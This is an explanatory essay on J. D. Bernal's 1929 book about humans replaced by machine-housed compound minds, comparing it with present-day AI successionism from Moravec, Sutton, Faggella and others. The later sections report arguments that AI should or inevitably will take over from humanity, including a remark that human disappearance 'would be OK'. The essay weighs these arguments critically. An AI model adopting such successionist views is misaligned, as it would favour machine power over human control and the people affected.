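# J. D. Bernal on the replacement of ordinary humanity, and the present debate over AI successors

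## What did Bernal think would replace ordinary humanity?

In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal published a short book predicting that part of the human race would turn itself, first by surgery and then by engineering, into long-lived minds housed in machinery and joined to one another, while the rest stayed as they were. The book is one of the most detailed early accounts of supersession, the replacement of ordinary human beings as the leading form of mind by something more capable. The idea is older than the computer, but it now comes up mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers and writers hold that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, a view called AI successionism. Others want human values or human control to last.

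### Bernal and the quarrel he joined

John Desmond Bernal, born in Ireland in 1901, made his name in X-ray crystallography, the science of working out how atoms are arranged in a solid from the way it scatters X-rays. According to Slingsby's *John Desmond Bernal*, he determined the structure of graphite at the Royal Institution in London and invented charts that made X-ray photographs easier to read. In 1927 he returned to Cambridge to run its new crystallography department. His friend, the novelist C. P. Snow, wrote in *Bernal, John Desmond* that his work there on proteins and other biological molecules effectively started molecular biology.

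He was also a lifelong communist, though accounts differ on when that began. Snow says he was already a believing Marxist, and also a believing Catholic, when he arrived at university. Rose and Rose (2017), in *Red Scientist*, date the book to the time "before and while he was becoming a Marxist". Either way, Marxist expectations about the state appear in the book's last chapter, where Bernal considers who will govern.

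The book belonged to To-Day and To-Morrow, a series of 110 short volumes about the future that C. K. Ogden edited for the publisher Kegan Paul. In February 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, and published it as *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1923). His boldest forecast was "ectogenesis", the growing of babies in artificial wombs. *Daedalus* did so well that Kegan Paul built the series on it, according to *To-Day and To-Morrow* (Oxford University Press, 2019). The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied with *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924). He feared that governments would use science "to promote the power of dominant groups" and that it would not make people happy.

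Five years later, Bernal borrowed Haldane's artificial wombs and had an answer to Russell about which group would dominate. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bernal, J D* records that the novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the influence of Bernal's book in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937).

### Three enemies, taken one at a time

The title of Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) lists the three traditional temptations of the Christian soul, which Bernal turns into three struggles. The world stands for the unintelligent forces of nature, such as heat, cold, matter and energy. The flesh stands for living things, above all the human body with its diseases. The devil stands for people's own desires and fears, their "imaginations and stupidities".

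Bernal thought forecasters made two opposite mistakes. They described the future they wanted, or they mistook the accidents of their own society for laws of the universe. He took his remedy from the geologist Charles Lyell, who explained the past by forces still at work. If the present state of things and the forces acting on it contain the future, a forecaster can start from those. But developments in different fields affect one another at rates nobody can predict, so Bernal separated the variables. For each struggle in turn, he supposed that progress continued while people stayed the same in every other respect, and then he combined the results.

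Combining the lines of development requires checking that each has reached the level the others need at that date, and that no advance makes another pointless. Nobody would build a synthetic food industry, for example, if blood could drive the body directly. The method also leaves out any discovery no one has yet imagined. Bernal admitted a "considerable chance" that such a discovery would change the whole course of development, but he went ahead because the alternative was to predict nothing.

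His chapter on the world shows both the method and its limits, because its argument already depends on the chapters that follow. People with unchanged bodies leave the Earth and settle in hollow globes about ten miles across, built from asteroids and powered by sunlight, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people. A critic might say that life in a globe would be dull. Bernal agrees that it would be for human beings as they are, so his answer relies on the later chapters, in which their interests have changed. Travel to other stars raises the same difficulty, since the journeys would last hundreds or thousands of years.

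### From surgery to the compound mind

Bernal thought the body wasted energy as a means of keeping a mind working. People were living more and more by mental activity, yet he reckoned that the limbs of a "civilized worker" took nine-tenths of the energy in the food. Haldane's preferred remedy was to alter the hereditary material. Bernal thought this would be slow and ultimately limited by what flesh and blood can do, whereas surgery could act directly. He conceded that surgery and biochemistry were too young for exact prediction, and asked readers to take his account as a "fable".

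In Bernal's account, the change begins when an eminent physiologist breaks his neck, or wears out his body beyond repair, and has to give up either his body or his life. Bernal says experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive, which he counted as three-quarters of the way to doing the same with a person's. A brain with no contact with the world would be as good as dead, but nerve impulses are electrical, so a surgeon could connect the nerves to apparatus that feeds signals in and carries commands out. If the first patients found the result tolerable, living this way might become the regular last stage of an ordinary life.

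In Bernal's account, a person begins in one of Haldane's ectogenetic factories and then has 60 to 120 years of ordinary life, which Bernal calls "larval" existence, free for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons then rework the old organs and graft on new ones, a stage Bernal compares to a chrysalis. After learning to use the new parts, the patient emerges as a mechanised man, Bernal's term for a human brain living on in an artificial body with added senses and limbs.

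In Bernal's description, the brain sits in a short cylinder of stiff fibrous material, in fluid at an even temperature, and an artificial heart, lung and digestive system supplies its blood. The eyes look into an optical box that can switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Other organs pick up radio, infra-red, ultra-violet and X-rays. The limbs are modelled on a crustacean's and range from fine manipulators to heavy levers, and another set of organs repairs the rest. Much of the equipment would not be attached. Sensors and tools could work at a great distance, and people could take turns using them, so most brains would have little reason to move.

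Bernal himself raises the objection that people could leave the body alone and build better machines outside it. He allows that an early patient might perform worse than a healthy person, but such a patient would still be better off than a dead one. The mechanised man gains a real advantage only once the inborn limits of body and mind, rather than the quality of outside equipment, hold people back. Bernal says this must happen "sooner or later" but gives no evidence about when.

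Bernal's mechanised man would still die, because brain cells in the best conditions might last 300 years, or perhaps 1,000. The next step would overcome this by joining brains together. Once a surgeon can connect a nerve to an electrical device, the same technique can connect it to a cell in someone else's brain, by radio as easily as by wire. People would at first use such links to exchange thoughts more efficiently, and later leave them open until several brains acted and remembered as one, which Bernal called a compound mind. Each brain would keep some individuality, because its internal connections would be denser than its connections to other brains. Older members would die and new ones join, but the dying would already have shared their memories and feelings with the others, so the whole would be immortal, barring catastrophe. Members would also specialise within a hierarchy of minds,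 with some looking after the others and some handling the senses.

Readers have doubted that this amounts to survival. A reviewer in New Zealand's *Taranaki Daily News* complained in *The Man of the Future* (December 1929) that Bernal had failed to distinguish the brain from the personality. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*, a scholarly account of the series, argues that a person's past thoughts may live on in others, but death still stops that person from having new ones. The closest Bernal comes to a reply is that each member would feel part of the whole more completely than any religious fanatic feels part of a sect. That might make death less frightening, but it does not show that the member who dies goes on living.

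In the last stage Bernal describes, the organic material disappears. Chemists learn to make living matter and then to improve on it, and the new material takes over memory and reflexes first. The brain spreads out into separate groups of cells, with every part open to repair. Synthetic devices replace the original cells as they fail. Bernal asserts without argument that such replacement "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness".

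Bernal points out that a being with hardly any body, and little need of oxygen or food, would not need the globes of his first chapter, and that a mind with no organic parts would be at home in cold, empty space. He leaves open whether the compound minds would merge into a single intelligence or multiply and come into conflict, though he thinks the distances involved make many minds more likely. The biological inheritance of the Earth would dwindle to a "curious relic", and a life that keeps "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old" would replace it, perhaps too gradually to notice. Later still, humanity might become clouds of atoms communicating by radiation, and finally light, and consciousness might end.

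Bernal wrote all this before anyone had built an electronic computer. Colossus, the first programmable electronic digital machine, was running at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, by the end of 1943. In a foreword dated 1968, Bernal listed the computer among the triumphs that had come since he wrote. Ego Media says that he never imagined anything except a human brain producing thoughts. That slightly overstates the case, because he did imagine synthetic brain cells, but in his scheme a synthetic mind always begins as a human one. H. Stafford Hatfield's *Automaton* (1928), in the same series, identified a "mechanical brain" as the invention still missing, but Hatfield could not see what form it would take either.

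### How humanity might split

For most of the book, Bernal writes as if "man" in general would change. He doesn't ask how many people would do so until the part on the devil. Many people already hated mechanisation, and he expected them to hate his bodily changes far more. As change sped up, their hostility would grow, but so would the power of the people causing it, and Bernal could not say which would grow faster. One possible outcome was that neither side would win and the human race would divide, with one part perfecting ordinary human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". He called this dimorphism, the biological term for a species having two forms.

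Evolution offered a precedent for a split in humanity, since more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. Every past aristocracy had either fallen or lost its distinction as its advantages spread to everyone else, which seemed to count against a split. Bernal's explanation was that aristocrats had differed only superficially from other people and had not been advancing in ways that would widen the gap. He thought a scientific elite that rebuilt its own bodies would differ deeply from other people and keep advancing.

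Bernal thought the elite would come to power by advising governments. Scientific bodies would begin as advisers and would probably never hold any other title, but as psychology became more rational, power would shift from force to advice until the advisers were the real sovereigns. They would run the world as "an efficient food and comfort machine" and spend the rest of their effort on research. Everyone else would have plenty, along with the arts and religion, while new psychological and physiological techniques kept them in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom".

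Bernal was answering Russell's worry that a dominant group would use science to rule. He argued that if the existing rulers tried this, they would grow inefficient, and the intelligent people they had shut out would overthrow them. Scientists could make such rule last, but only while their power over nature kept increasing. Otherwise they too would become "a perfectly ordinary aristocracy". This does not remove Russell's worry, because a dominant group would still be using science to rule. Bernal explained only why a competent group would be harder to overthrow.

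Bernal thought the division between the experts and everyone else would be hard to reverse once the experts began to alter their bodies. He estimated that the experts and those who thought like them made up perhaps ten per cent of the world's population. Leaving the rest alone would avoid the struggle that would follow any attempt to change everybody. Contented people might well tolerate a minority of useful fanatics, and by the time they understood what had happened, they could do nothing about it.

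Bernal then described the obstacles to scientists separating from the rest of humanity. Science relied on everyone else for money, technical help and a growing number of routine workers. It also needed more first-class minds than a closed caste could produce, so it had to recruit from the whole population. This recruitment helped preserve what he judged the strongest barrier, the scientists' fellow feeling for other people. Apart from their work, scientists were like everyone else, and the suggestion that they were founding a new species and abandoning the rest would have shocked them. As long as individual scientists felt that way, he wrote, dimorphism "would be impossible".

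He expected these barriers to weaken all the same:

- Scientists would gain control of large funds, and their corporations might become almost independent states, running experiments that outsiders could no longer judge.
- Capitalist governments would probably not allow this, so he thought "complete proletarian dictatorship" would very likely come first. In a secure Soviet state the scientific institutions would gradually become the government.
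- Scientists in that position would come to identify with the progress of science more than with any class, nation or wider humanity.
- Schools would teach everyone else to rank scientific values above moral and political ones, which would weaken any opposition.

These points mainly concern money and loyalty. The need for talent is harder to dismiss. Bernal replies only that this need would last until someone could recognise a future genius in an infant or an ovum, or produce one from any child by education. If neither became possible, the experts would have to keep recruiting from the people they were leaving behind.

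Bernal described two possible outcomes for unaltered humans. If the world did not have room for both kinds, the altered would be obliged "in self-defense" to reduce the number of unaltered humans until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. He did not say what threat such a docile population would pose. If the altered had already left for space, the unaltered could keep the Earth, which might become "a human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would not know they were there for observation and experiment.

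Bernal gave the scheme as a whole, "or something like it", "about an even chance of occurring". He was judging from causes he could see at work in 1929; he made no calculation and gave no date. He also described ways in which the scheme could fail. A crisis in industrial civilisation might give the enemies of the machine an opportunity. Or a better psychology might satisfy people's ordinary desires so fully that nobody had energy left for science, and humanity would settle permanently into a life of eating, friendship, love-making, dancing and song.

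## Did Bernal want this to happen?

Bernal predicted the change only in the modest sense of giving it even odds, which doesn't show whether he wanted it, since people also forecast what they dread. He accepted the change despite some discomfort, seeing no good reason to resist it, and his wording shows that he preferred it to the alternatives. He stopped just short of recommending that people work to bring it about, though some later readers thought he had recommended it.

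### Desire and fate

Bernal begins by saying that there are "two futures, the future of desire and the future of fate", and that people have never learned to tell them apart. The first is the future people want, whether a Christian heaven or a reformer's utopia, and the second is what will happen regardless. A scientist who studies the future has to put aside any preference among outcomes, because in prediction desires are "the most delusive guides". Bernal doubted that anyone could fully manage this. He also saw that desires were becoming the main cause of change, although people rarely got the change they wanted.

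This rule helps explain his cool tone, so his lack of open enthusiasm is weak evidence that he felt none. The passages where he judges instead of describing are better evidence of what he felt.

Some of the phrases that sound most like approval are less clear in context. When Bernal calls normal man "an evolutionary dead end", he could be making a factual claim about a species that has stopped changing. But he adds that mechanical man is "more in the true tradition of a further evolution", and "true tradition" is praise. He uses the phrase "the humanity that counts" when comparing points of view. From one, the scientists leave humanity behind. From another, the humanity that counts seems to change all together and leaves behind "those too stupid or too stubborn to change". Bernal does not say that he holds the second view, though the insult makes it sound as if he does.

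He also remarks that the human zoo "should please both sides", since the scientists would get their knowledge and the humanists their good life on Earth. He then says that this prospect somehow fails, because people secretly want a supernatural ending and not a probable one, so the remark is at least half ironic. It is still odd, because the humanists would be content only as long as they did not know they were living in a zoo. That would be good enough for them only if a pleasant life were all that mattered.

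Bernal denied that happiness is the purpose of life. He expected his successors to control their own feelings, and thought that most people of his own time, given that power, would settle into permanent ecstasy. The man of the future, he writes, "will probably have discovered that happiness is not an end of life". People can discover only what is true, so the word "discovered" commits Bernal to the claim. A few lines later he calls daring and experiment "the essential quality of life", this time in his own voice. This is the plainest statement of value in the book, and it favours those who go on changing. In *J. D. Bernal, The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the critic John Pistelli (2018) notes the same preference when he writes that Bernal "worries that psychoanalysis will actually make us happy".

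Bernal admits, however, that he shared the distaste he expected the bodily changes he describes to arouse: "I have felt it myself in imagining them." He mentions Aldous Huxley, D. H. Lawrence and Bertrand Russell as writers who had lost faith in mechanisation or in science, and asks whether they were foreseeing the fall of machine civilisation or mourning a lost past. He concludes that each person must follow his own desires while accepting that an opponent "may be as right as himself", and adds that the event will show which of them was right after they are dead. Events can show whether machine civilisation falls, but not whether the winning side deserved to win, and Bernal does not separate the two questions.

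His other reservations are about accuracy and danger. He called the mechanised man a fable out of caution, which has no bearing on whether he liked the idea. He expected people to alter their bodies without considering the effects on their minds, and these effects might "wreck the whole organism" or greatly increase its powers. He also did not expect wisdom to make anyone safer, since people who know more and want more will also dare more. He goes straight on to praise daring rather than treating this danger as a reason to slow down.

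Bernal sets out no programme and asks nobody to do anything. He comes closest to a recommendation when he says that people "badly need" a small sense organ for detecting radio. Yet his subtitle counts human desires and fears among the "enemies of the rational soul", and he says that people can leave the Earth and master the body "only if we first expel the devil". The distaste he admits to feeling is part of that devil. He leans the same way in his closing question, which asks whether people, who can now see that the future depends on what they do, will "turn away from something that offends the very nature of our earliest desires", or whether their new powers will change those desires. He gives no answer, but "earliest" suggests desires that people might outgrow.

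In *Worldly Devils* (2015), the historian Patrick McCray concludes that between "the humanizers and the mechanizers" Bernal "optimistically sided with the latter". Bernal did side with the mechanizers, but "optimistically" is harder to reconcile with his even odds and his view that the dangers never diminish.

### The argument from changing desires

Bernal knew that his scheme would strike readers as "a very pointless occupation". His reply is the main philosophical argument of the book, and it takes him only a few lines:

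1. People pursue the near future that they now desire.
2. Reaching it changes them.
3. Once changed, they desire something new.

Bernal concludes only that life need never go stale while development continues. To answer the charge of pointlessness, he must also conclude that people's distaste today cannot determine what later beings should value, because those beings will judge their lives by desires that nobody has yet.

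Bernal's example is an educated Athenian, who might not have thought the civilisation of 1929 a worthy result of his efforts. Few people now would treat the Athenian's verdict as final, since he probably took slavery for granted and would have found much of modern equality absurd. Past generations have often recoiled from changes that their descendants were right to welcome. Bernal also makes a good point about the "very sane reactionaries" who urge people to remain in their natural state. He says that what they call natural is usually "the last stage but one" in their own cultural history.

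But the same reasoning would excuse any change that altered the judges. If a government drugged its subjects until they loved it, their earlier horror would count for nothing, because they would now desire something new. Bernal's book contains two similar cases. The masses whom the scientists keep docile would presumably approve of their rulers, and a humanity that had settled for good into love-making, dancing and song would want nothing else. If later approval were enough, both outcomes would be as good as the compound mind, yet Bernal treats the second as a way for development to stop. To rank these futures, he needs a standard that does not depend on what the survivors want. His standard is daring and experiment, but he never argues for it, so he gives the contented dancers no reason to live by it.

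The Athenian and the mechanised man also differ in how their values change. Opponents of slavery persuaded people partly by arguing from things those people already cared about. An Athenian brought forward in time could listen to those arguments and perhaps change his mind. The mechanised man gets at least some of his new values from an operation whose mental effects, according to Bernal, nobody can predict. Those values may be good, but the fact that the operation produced them is no reason to think so.

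The argument also doesn't help the people who have to decide. They have only their present desires to go on, and if those aren't grounds for condemning the change, they aren't grounds for recommending it either.

The newspaper reviewer who doubted that Bernal's linked brains would still be the same people also raised this difficulty. *The Man of the Future* asks whether the scientist, "as a man", wants these things himself. The reviewer says that Bernal admits his own picture is repulsive, and gets around this only by giving future man "an increasing power to desire his own grim handiwork".

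### Lewis on those who choose other people's values

In the argument from changing desires, no particular person or group changes them, but in Bernal's account of government, the scientists in charge shape everyone else's desires. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, attacked this kind of power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people hold over others, and that earlier generations hold over later ones. He thought that once this power extended to shaping human character, a small group he called the Conditioners would decide what everyone after them thought good.

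Lewis then argued that traditional morality, which he called the Tao, could not guide the Conditioners' own choices, because they would regard it as one more thing to manufacture. They would instead act on whichever impulses were strongest, and impulses come from heredity, digestion and chance. Nature would then rule the Conditioners, and through them everyone else, just when humanity seemed to have conquered it.

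This objection undermines the third step of Bernal's argument. If an authority chooses people's new desires, their later approval only reflects that choice and is not independent evidence that it was good. Bernal's defenders could answer that his mechanised men agree to their own transformation, usually after a long ordinary life, so the objection applies less to them than to the people they govern. They could also point out that parents and teachers have always shaped the values of the young. Lewis had considered this, and said that older teachers were bound by the values they passed on, while the Conditioners would stand outside the values they instilled. That difference is real, but Lewis's conclusion depends on the less certain claim that people who step outside traditional morality have nothing left but impulse.

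*Inside Out or Outside In*, an essay on Lewis and Dostoevsky, traces the hope that science will save humanity to a presumption that no genuine scientist could be a nihilist. Bernal trusted scientists less than that. He thought fellow feeling held them back for the present, but he also wrote that "their curiosity and its effects may be stronger than their humanity".

The evidence suggests that Lewis was answering writers other than Bernal, and no direct link between the two has been proven. Public Discourse notes that Lewis said his novel *That Hideous Strength* (1945) had the same "serious 'point'" behind it as *The Abolition of Man*. The scientists in the novel keep a severed head alive with machinery, much as Bernal's surgeons keep a brain alive in a cylinder. But A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Sarcasta-Review of the Ransom Trilogy by J.B.S. Haldane* (2015) places the trilogy that includes the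 novel in opposition to the fiction of H. G. Wells, Olaf Stapledon and Haldane. Lewisiana's *Quotations and Allusions* adds that the philosophy behind such writing repelled Lewis, and that Haldane's essay "The Last Judgment" had inspired Stapledon. Stapledon also acknowledged a debt to Bernal, so some of Bernal's ideas may have reached Lewis indirectly.

Haldane replied to Lewis in an essay called "Auld Hornie, F.R.S." He took Lewis to mean that applying science to human affairs "can only lead to hell". He answered that outside Germany and Italy very few notable scientists had become Fascists, whereas a much larger share of clergymen, lawyers and writers had given in to Fascism. This defends the character of scientists, but Lewis thought that even well-meaning Conditioners would have nothing to guide them.

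### Bernal's readers, and his own second look

In February 1929, London's *Daily Herald* ran headlines about the book that included "NO MORE SEX!" and "MEN WITH EARS UNDER LUNGS" (quoted in McCray). But Bernal had written that the sexual instincts would change beyond recognition without disappearing. He guessed that part of their energy would go into research and a much larger part into art.

In a foreword dated November 1968, for an edition published in 1970, Bernal wrote that he had "a great attachment" to the book and thought it still had "validity in its own right". Energy supplies had outrun his predictions, and rockets had reached space. He ranked the discovery of the double helix structure of DNA as the greatest in modern science. He criticised the later chapters. He still thought the section on the devil the most important, but found its language too Freudian. He wrote that the closing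 chapters, where he had forecast a divided humanity, "need most alteration and real predictive power", and he hoped that the study of animal behaviour would help.

He was therefore less sure of the social forecast but did not withdraw it. He did not repeat the even odds or say whether he still felt the distaste or valued daring above happiness. The foreword is barely two pages long, so these omissions prove little.

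The physicist Freeman Dyson discussed the book in a lecture in Bernal's honour at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972. Michael McNeil later posted the text to an online discussion group. Dyson thought that "astonishingly little" of the book had proved wrong. He said that Bernal "prescribed" space colonies, artificial organs and the conscious control of emotion, which turned a forecast into advice. He agreed that moving into space would let humanity divide without intolerable strife, but he left out the zoo and the passage about reducing the numbers of the unaltered. McCray (2015), in *The Pipe Dreams of Physicists*, says that the success of the Apollo programme helped shape Dyson's ideas about the future, but Dyson told his audience that the moon landings made little difference to the plausibility of Bernal's vision.

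Dyson disagreed with Bernal about how to defeat the devil. By Dyson's account, Bernal expected socialist organisation and applied psychology to do it. Dyson preferred to rely on old virtues such as courage, unselfishness and good humour, which he found in William Bradford, a governor of the Plymouth colony in Massachusetts. He wanted people to "preserve intact these qualities of the human species" for centuries to come. This is in effect a reply to Bernal's second step, since it implies that people might live on comets, as Dyson hoped, without changing in the ways that matter most. But Dyson's ending weakens that reply. He closed with Bernal's unanswered question, and said that Bradford must often have pondered it while watching the first children born in New England "depart from the ways of their fathers".

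Later readers, including the science writer Philip Ball, have placed Bernal in the history of transhumanism, the movement that seeks to extend human abilities radically through technology. In Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild*, an extract from a 2019 book, Ball accepts transhumanists' word that they do not find the human body repulsive, but observes that they tend to treat it in their plans as "flawed at best". This is true of Bernal, who called the limbs of a civilised worker "mere parasites".

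A 2025 essay in the online magazine UnHerd gives the harshest verdict, calling the work "a hideous little book". The essayist finds it "truly demonic" where Bernal treats human psychology as an enemy, and links his outlook to that of the entrepreneurs now building AI and planning to settle space. Bernal's wording gives this reading a good deal of support, but the essayist leaves out Bernal's distaste, his even odds and his concession to opponents. The essayist also merges two outcomes that Bernal kept separate into one in which an elite first reduces the masses and then keeps the rest in a zoo.

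Bernal does not quite fit the essayist's diagnosis of nihilism, a sense that "life as we know it is basically meaningless". He imagined even his transformed humans living a long ordinary life first, and he thought that those who stayed behind might develop "a fully-balanced humanity". He seems to have thought such a life good in its way, but he did not want everyone to stop there.

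## How do today's arguments for AI successors compare with Bernal's?

Bernal's argument from changing desires works only if people live through the change, because it depends on their desires catching up with it. Many of today's advocates of AI successors cannot use this argument and need other reasons to welcome what is coming. The successors they describe are machines that were never people, so nobody starts out repelled by the change and ends up content with it.

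### Who the successors would be

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke noticed the difference in the 1963 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, where he wrote that many people found the idea of machines combining with humans "even more horrifying" than the idea of machines replacing them. He thought Bernal had probably been the first to suggest combining, in a passage that Fehlinger copied out in the mailing-list post *Re* (2001).

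The philosopher Émile Torres divides the present debate in nearly the same place. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects that the term draws attention only to people who would build AI from scratch and let it displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island". It hides a larger group who want "transformed versions" of human beings to take over, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres opposes both groups and calls both pro-extinctionist, a label many of those named would surely reject.

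Bernal belongs mainly with the advocates of transformed humans. The artificial life he expected chemists to make would be "ancillary to human activity", and people would let it evolve freely only in experiments. His complaint about free evolution is that it takes too long, and he says nothing here about escape or rebellion, so the restriction was not a safety measure.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes both kinds of successor. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresees a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he admits that being "grandly upstaged" by machines would be disappointing, and looks for a way to join them. He rejects genetic engineering, much as Bernal rejected Haldane's altered heredity, because protein survives only in a narrow range of conditions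 and neurons are slow. He then considers putting a human brain in a robot body, which is roughly Bernal's mechanised man, but this would leave "our biggest handicap", the brain's fixed intelligence.

Moravec proposes moving the mind out of the brain. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that reproduces its activity. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, continuing until the skull is empty. Bernal also ended with a synthetic brain, but he imagined it as a physical apparatus, whereas Moravec's patient becomes a program that can run a thousand times faster, copy itself and travel between planets by laser.

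These minds could also merge memories, which recalls Bernal's compound mind, although Moravec, unlike Bernal, expected the idea of identity to lose its present meaning. Neither *After Life* nor Moravec's synopsis of his later book *Robot* (1999) mentions Bernal, and the likeness alone does not show that he borrowed from Bernal. Some people still hope to upload their minds. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host, by one guest's account, told a table of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically.

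Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", but he did not say which of the two he expected.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, comes closer to pure AI successionism. He uses "worthy successor" to mean an AI so valuable that humans should want it to take over the future, although guests on his podcast have stretched the term. The title of one interview, *Joe Carlsmith*, describes the successor as "a wiser, AI-powered civilization". In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*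 (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool, Faggella told him this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed.

The guests did not all want the same successor, which supports Torres's point. One biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and then "take it off the leash". A researcher from a large AI company did not mind if no humans survived.

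The Google co-founder Larry Page had argued in favor of digital life ten years earlier, at a birthday party for Elon Musk. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled that Page called it "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism". Musk's own view is now less clear. In October 2026 he posted about humanity as a "biological bootloader", and people dispute what he meant. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, so the phrase could describe humanity's role without approving of it.

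### What they would inherit

Bernal thought the new life would keep "all of the spirit" of the old, because each stage would grow out of living people who remembered the stage before. A separately built AI has no such memories, so its advocates have to name something else that humanity passes on.

Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. People already store much of what they know outside their genes, in libraries and computers. He expected these machines to "share our goals and values" (quoted in The Futurist, 1999).

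His account of what happens later makes this doubtful. Moravec's *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the synopsis of *Robot*, gives the future to "wild" intelligences "beyond our constraints". He explained where they might come from in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Platt's *Superhumanism*. A company run by robots could go out of business and abandon its research division in space, where the machines would go on competing and evolving as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Bernal expected people to prevent this kind of free evolution. Moravec still thought such machines would take an interest in their human ancestors, but a long competition for energy and materials would favour whatever values helped them win, whether or not people had given them those values.

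Sutton told Patel that whether to treat AIs as kin feels to him like a choice. In his view, people can call AIs their offspring and celebrate the AIs' achievements, or say "they're not us" and be horrified. Patel replied that the Nazis were human, and that most people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. This is a good answer, because what successors care about matters more than whether they count as family.

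Sutton describes plants, animals and people as replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. In what he calls the "age of design", intelligent things are built by makers who do understand them, can alter them quickly, and may themselves be AIs. He ranks this change with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. Bernal made a similar claim in 1929, when he wrote that intelligent methods were "bound to supersede the unconscious mechanism of growth and reproduction". He too compared the coming change with the first appearance of life on Earth.

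But Sutton also wants AI to learn from its own experience, and a system that does so will acquire knowledge and habits that nobody designed. Its makers may not understand the resulting system, even if they understand how it learns.

Faggella thinks consciousness is what successors most need to inherit. According to Vox, he asked the symposium to think of it as a flame that humanity carries for now, and to consider whether humanity is the best torch. The researcher who did not mind extinction set a much lower standard, one that almost any chatbot would meet. He said that AI had learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

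### How certain the change is

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can act for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

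The research steps are the easiest to accept, and the third step could come true even if the second did not, since engineers often build things before they fully understand them. The lack of a world authority is not enough to support Sutton's argument. Nobody can simply order the research to stop, but the countries capable of it might still agree to limit this one technology without agreeing on how to run the world.

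The argument depends most on its last step. Intelligence helps explain why humans dominate other animals, but the cleverest people do not usually rule. Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so by his definition any intelligent machine must have goals. But its owners could have set those goals, and the machine need not hold any resources of its own. This is roughly what Carson hoped for when he called AI a tool.

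Even if all four steps are right, they show only that power will pass to something more intelligent. They do not show that humans will disappear or that the result will be good. Humans themselves share the planet with many species they could wipe out, and Sutton himself says the outcomes could be good or bad. Patel accepted every step and the conclusion, but wanted to know what kind of change was coming before he welcomed it, pointing out that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too.

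Bernal reached a similar conclusion to Sutton's from almost the opposite premise. Sutton expects succession because nobody is in charge, whereas Bernal expected scientific advisers to end up in charge of everything. Bernal was also much less confident. He gave his scheme about an even chance, while Sutton calls his own four steps "sure to happen".

In his synopsis, Moravec calls the development of intelligent machines a "near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, but he told Platt only that his whole projection of the future was at least 50 per cent probable. Unlike Bernal, he calculated when the hardware would be ready. In *After Life* he starts from the retina, which sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each signal, or a billion instructions a second. He reckoned the whole brain was equivalent to 10,000 retinas,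 which would require 10 trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so a supercomputer would reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The calculation does not cover when anyone will know how to program the hardware or what the machines will do afterwards.

Faggella's main claim does not depend on any forecast. If a worthy successor would be better than humanity, people have a reason to want one even if they are unlikely to get one.

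### What would make it good

Bernal's standard was daring and experiment, and Moravec had similar tastes. He asked Platt whether people really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and said his purpose was to push towards "expanded possibilities". He also argued, more practically, that sooner or later a comet, a disease or a change in the sun will bring a disaster that people cannot survive as they are. That risk is a good reason to have hardier descendants somewhere, but it does not require anyone else to make way for them.

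Sutton gave Patel several reasons to think positively about succession. People have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and AI would mean they had succeeded. The universe would enter its age of design, and humans could be proud of bringing it about. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. But people can be proud of a discovery and still dislike what others do with it, and a bad state of the world justifies only changes that are likely to improve it.

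Sutton went further in remarks quoted in an essay by David A. Price, which the *Wall Street Journal* published in October 2025. As Landymore quotes him, Sutton said that humans are "the most interesting part of the universe right now" but might not always be. Most species die out, and he saw nothing sacred about the human species. If humans were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he thought their disappearance "would be OK".

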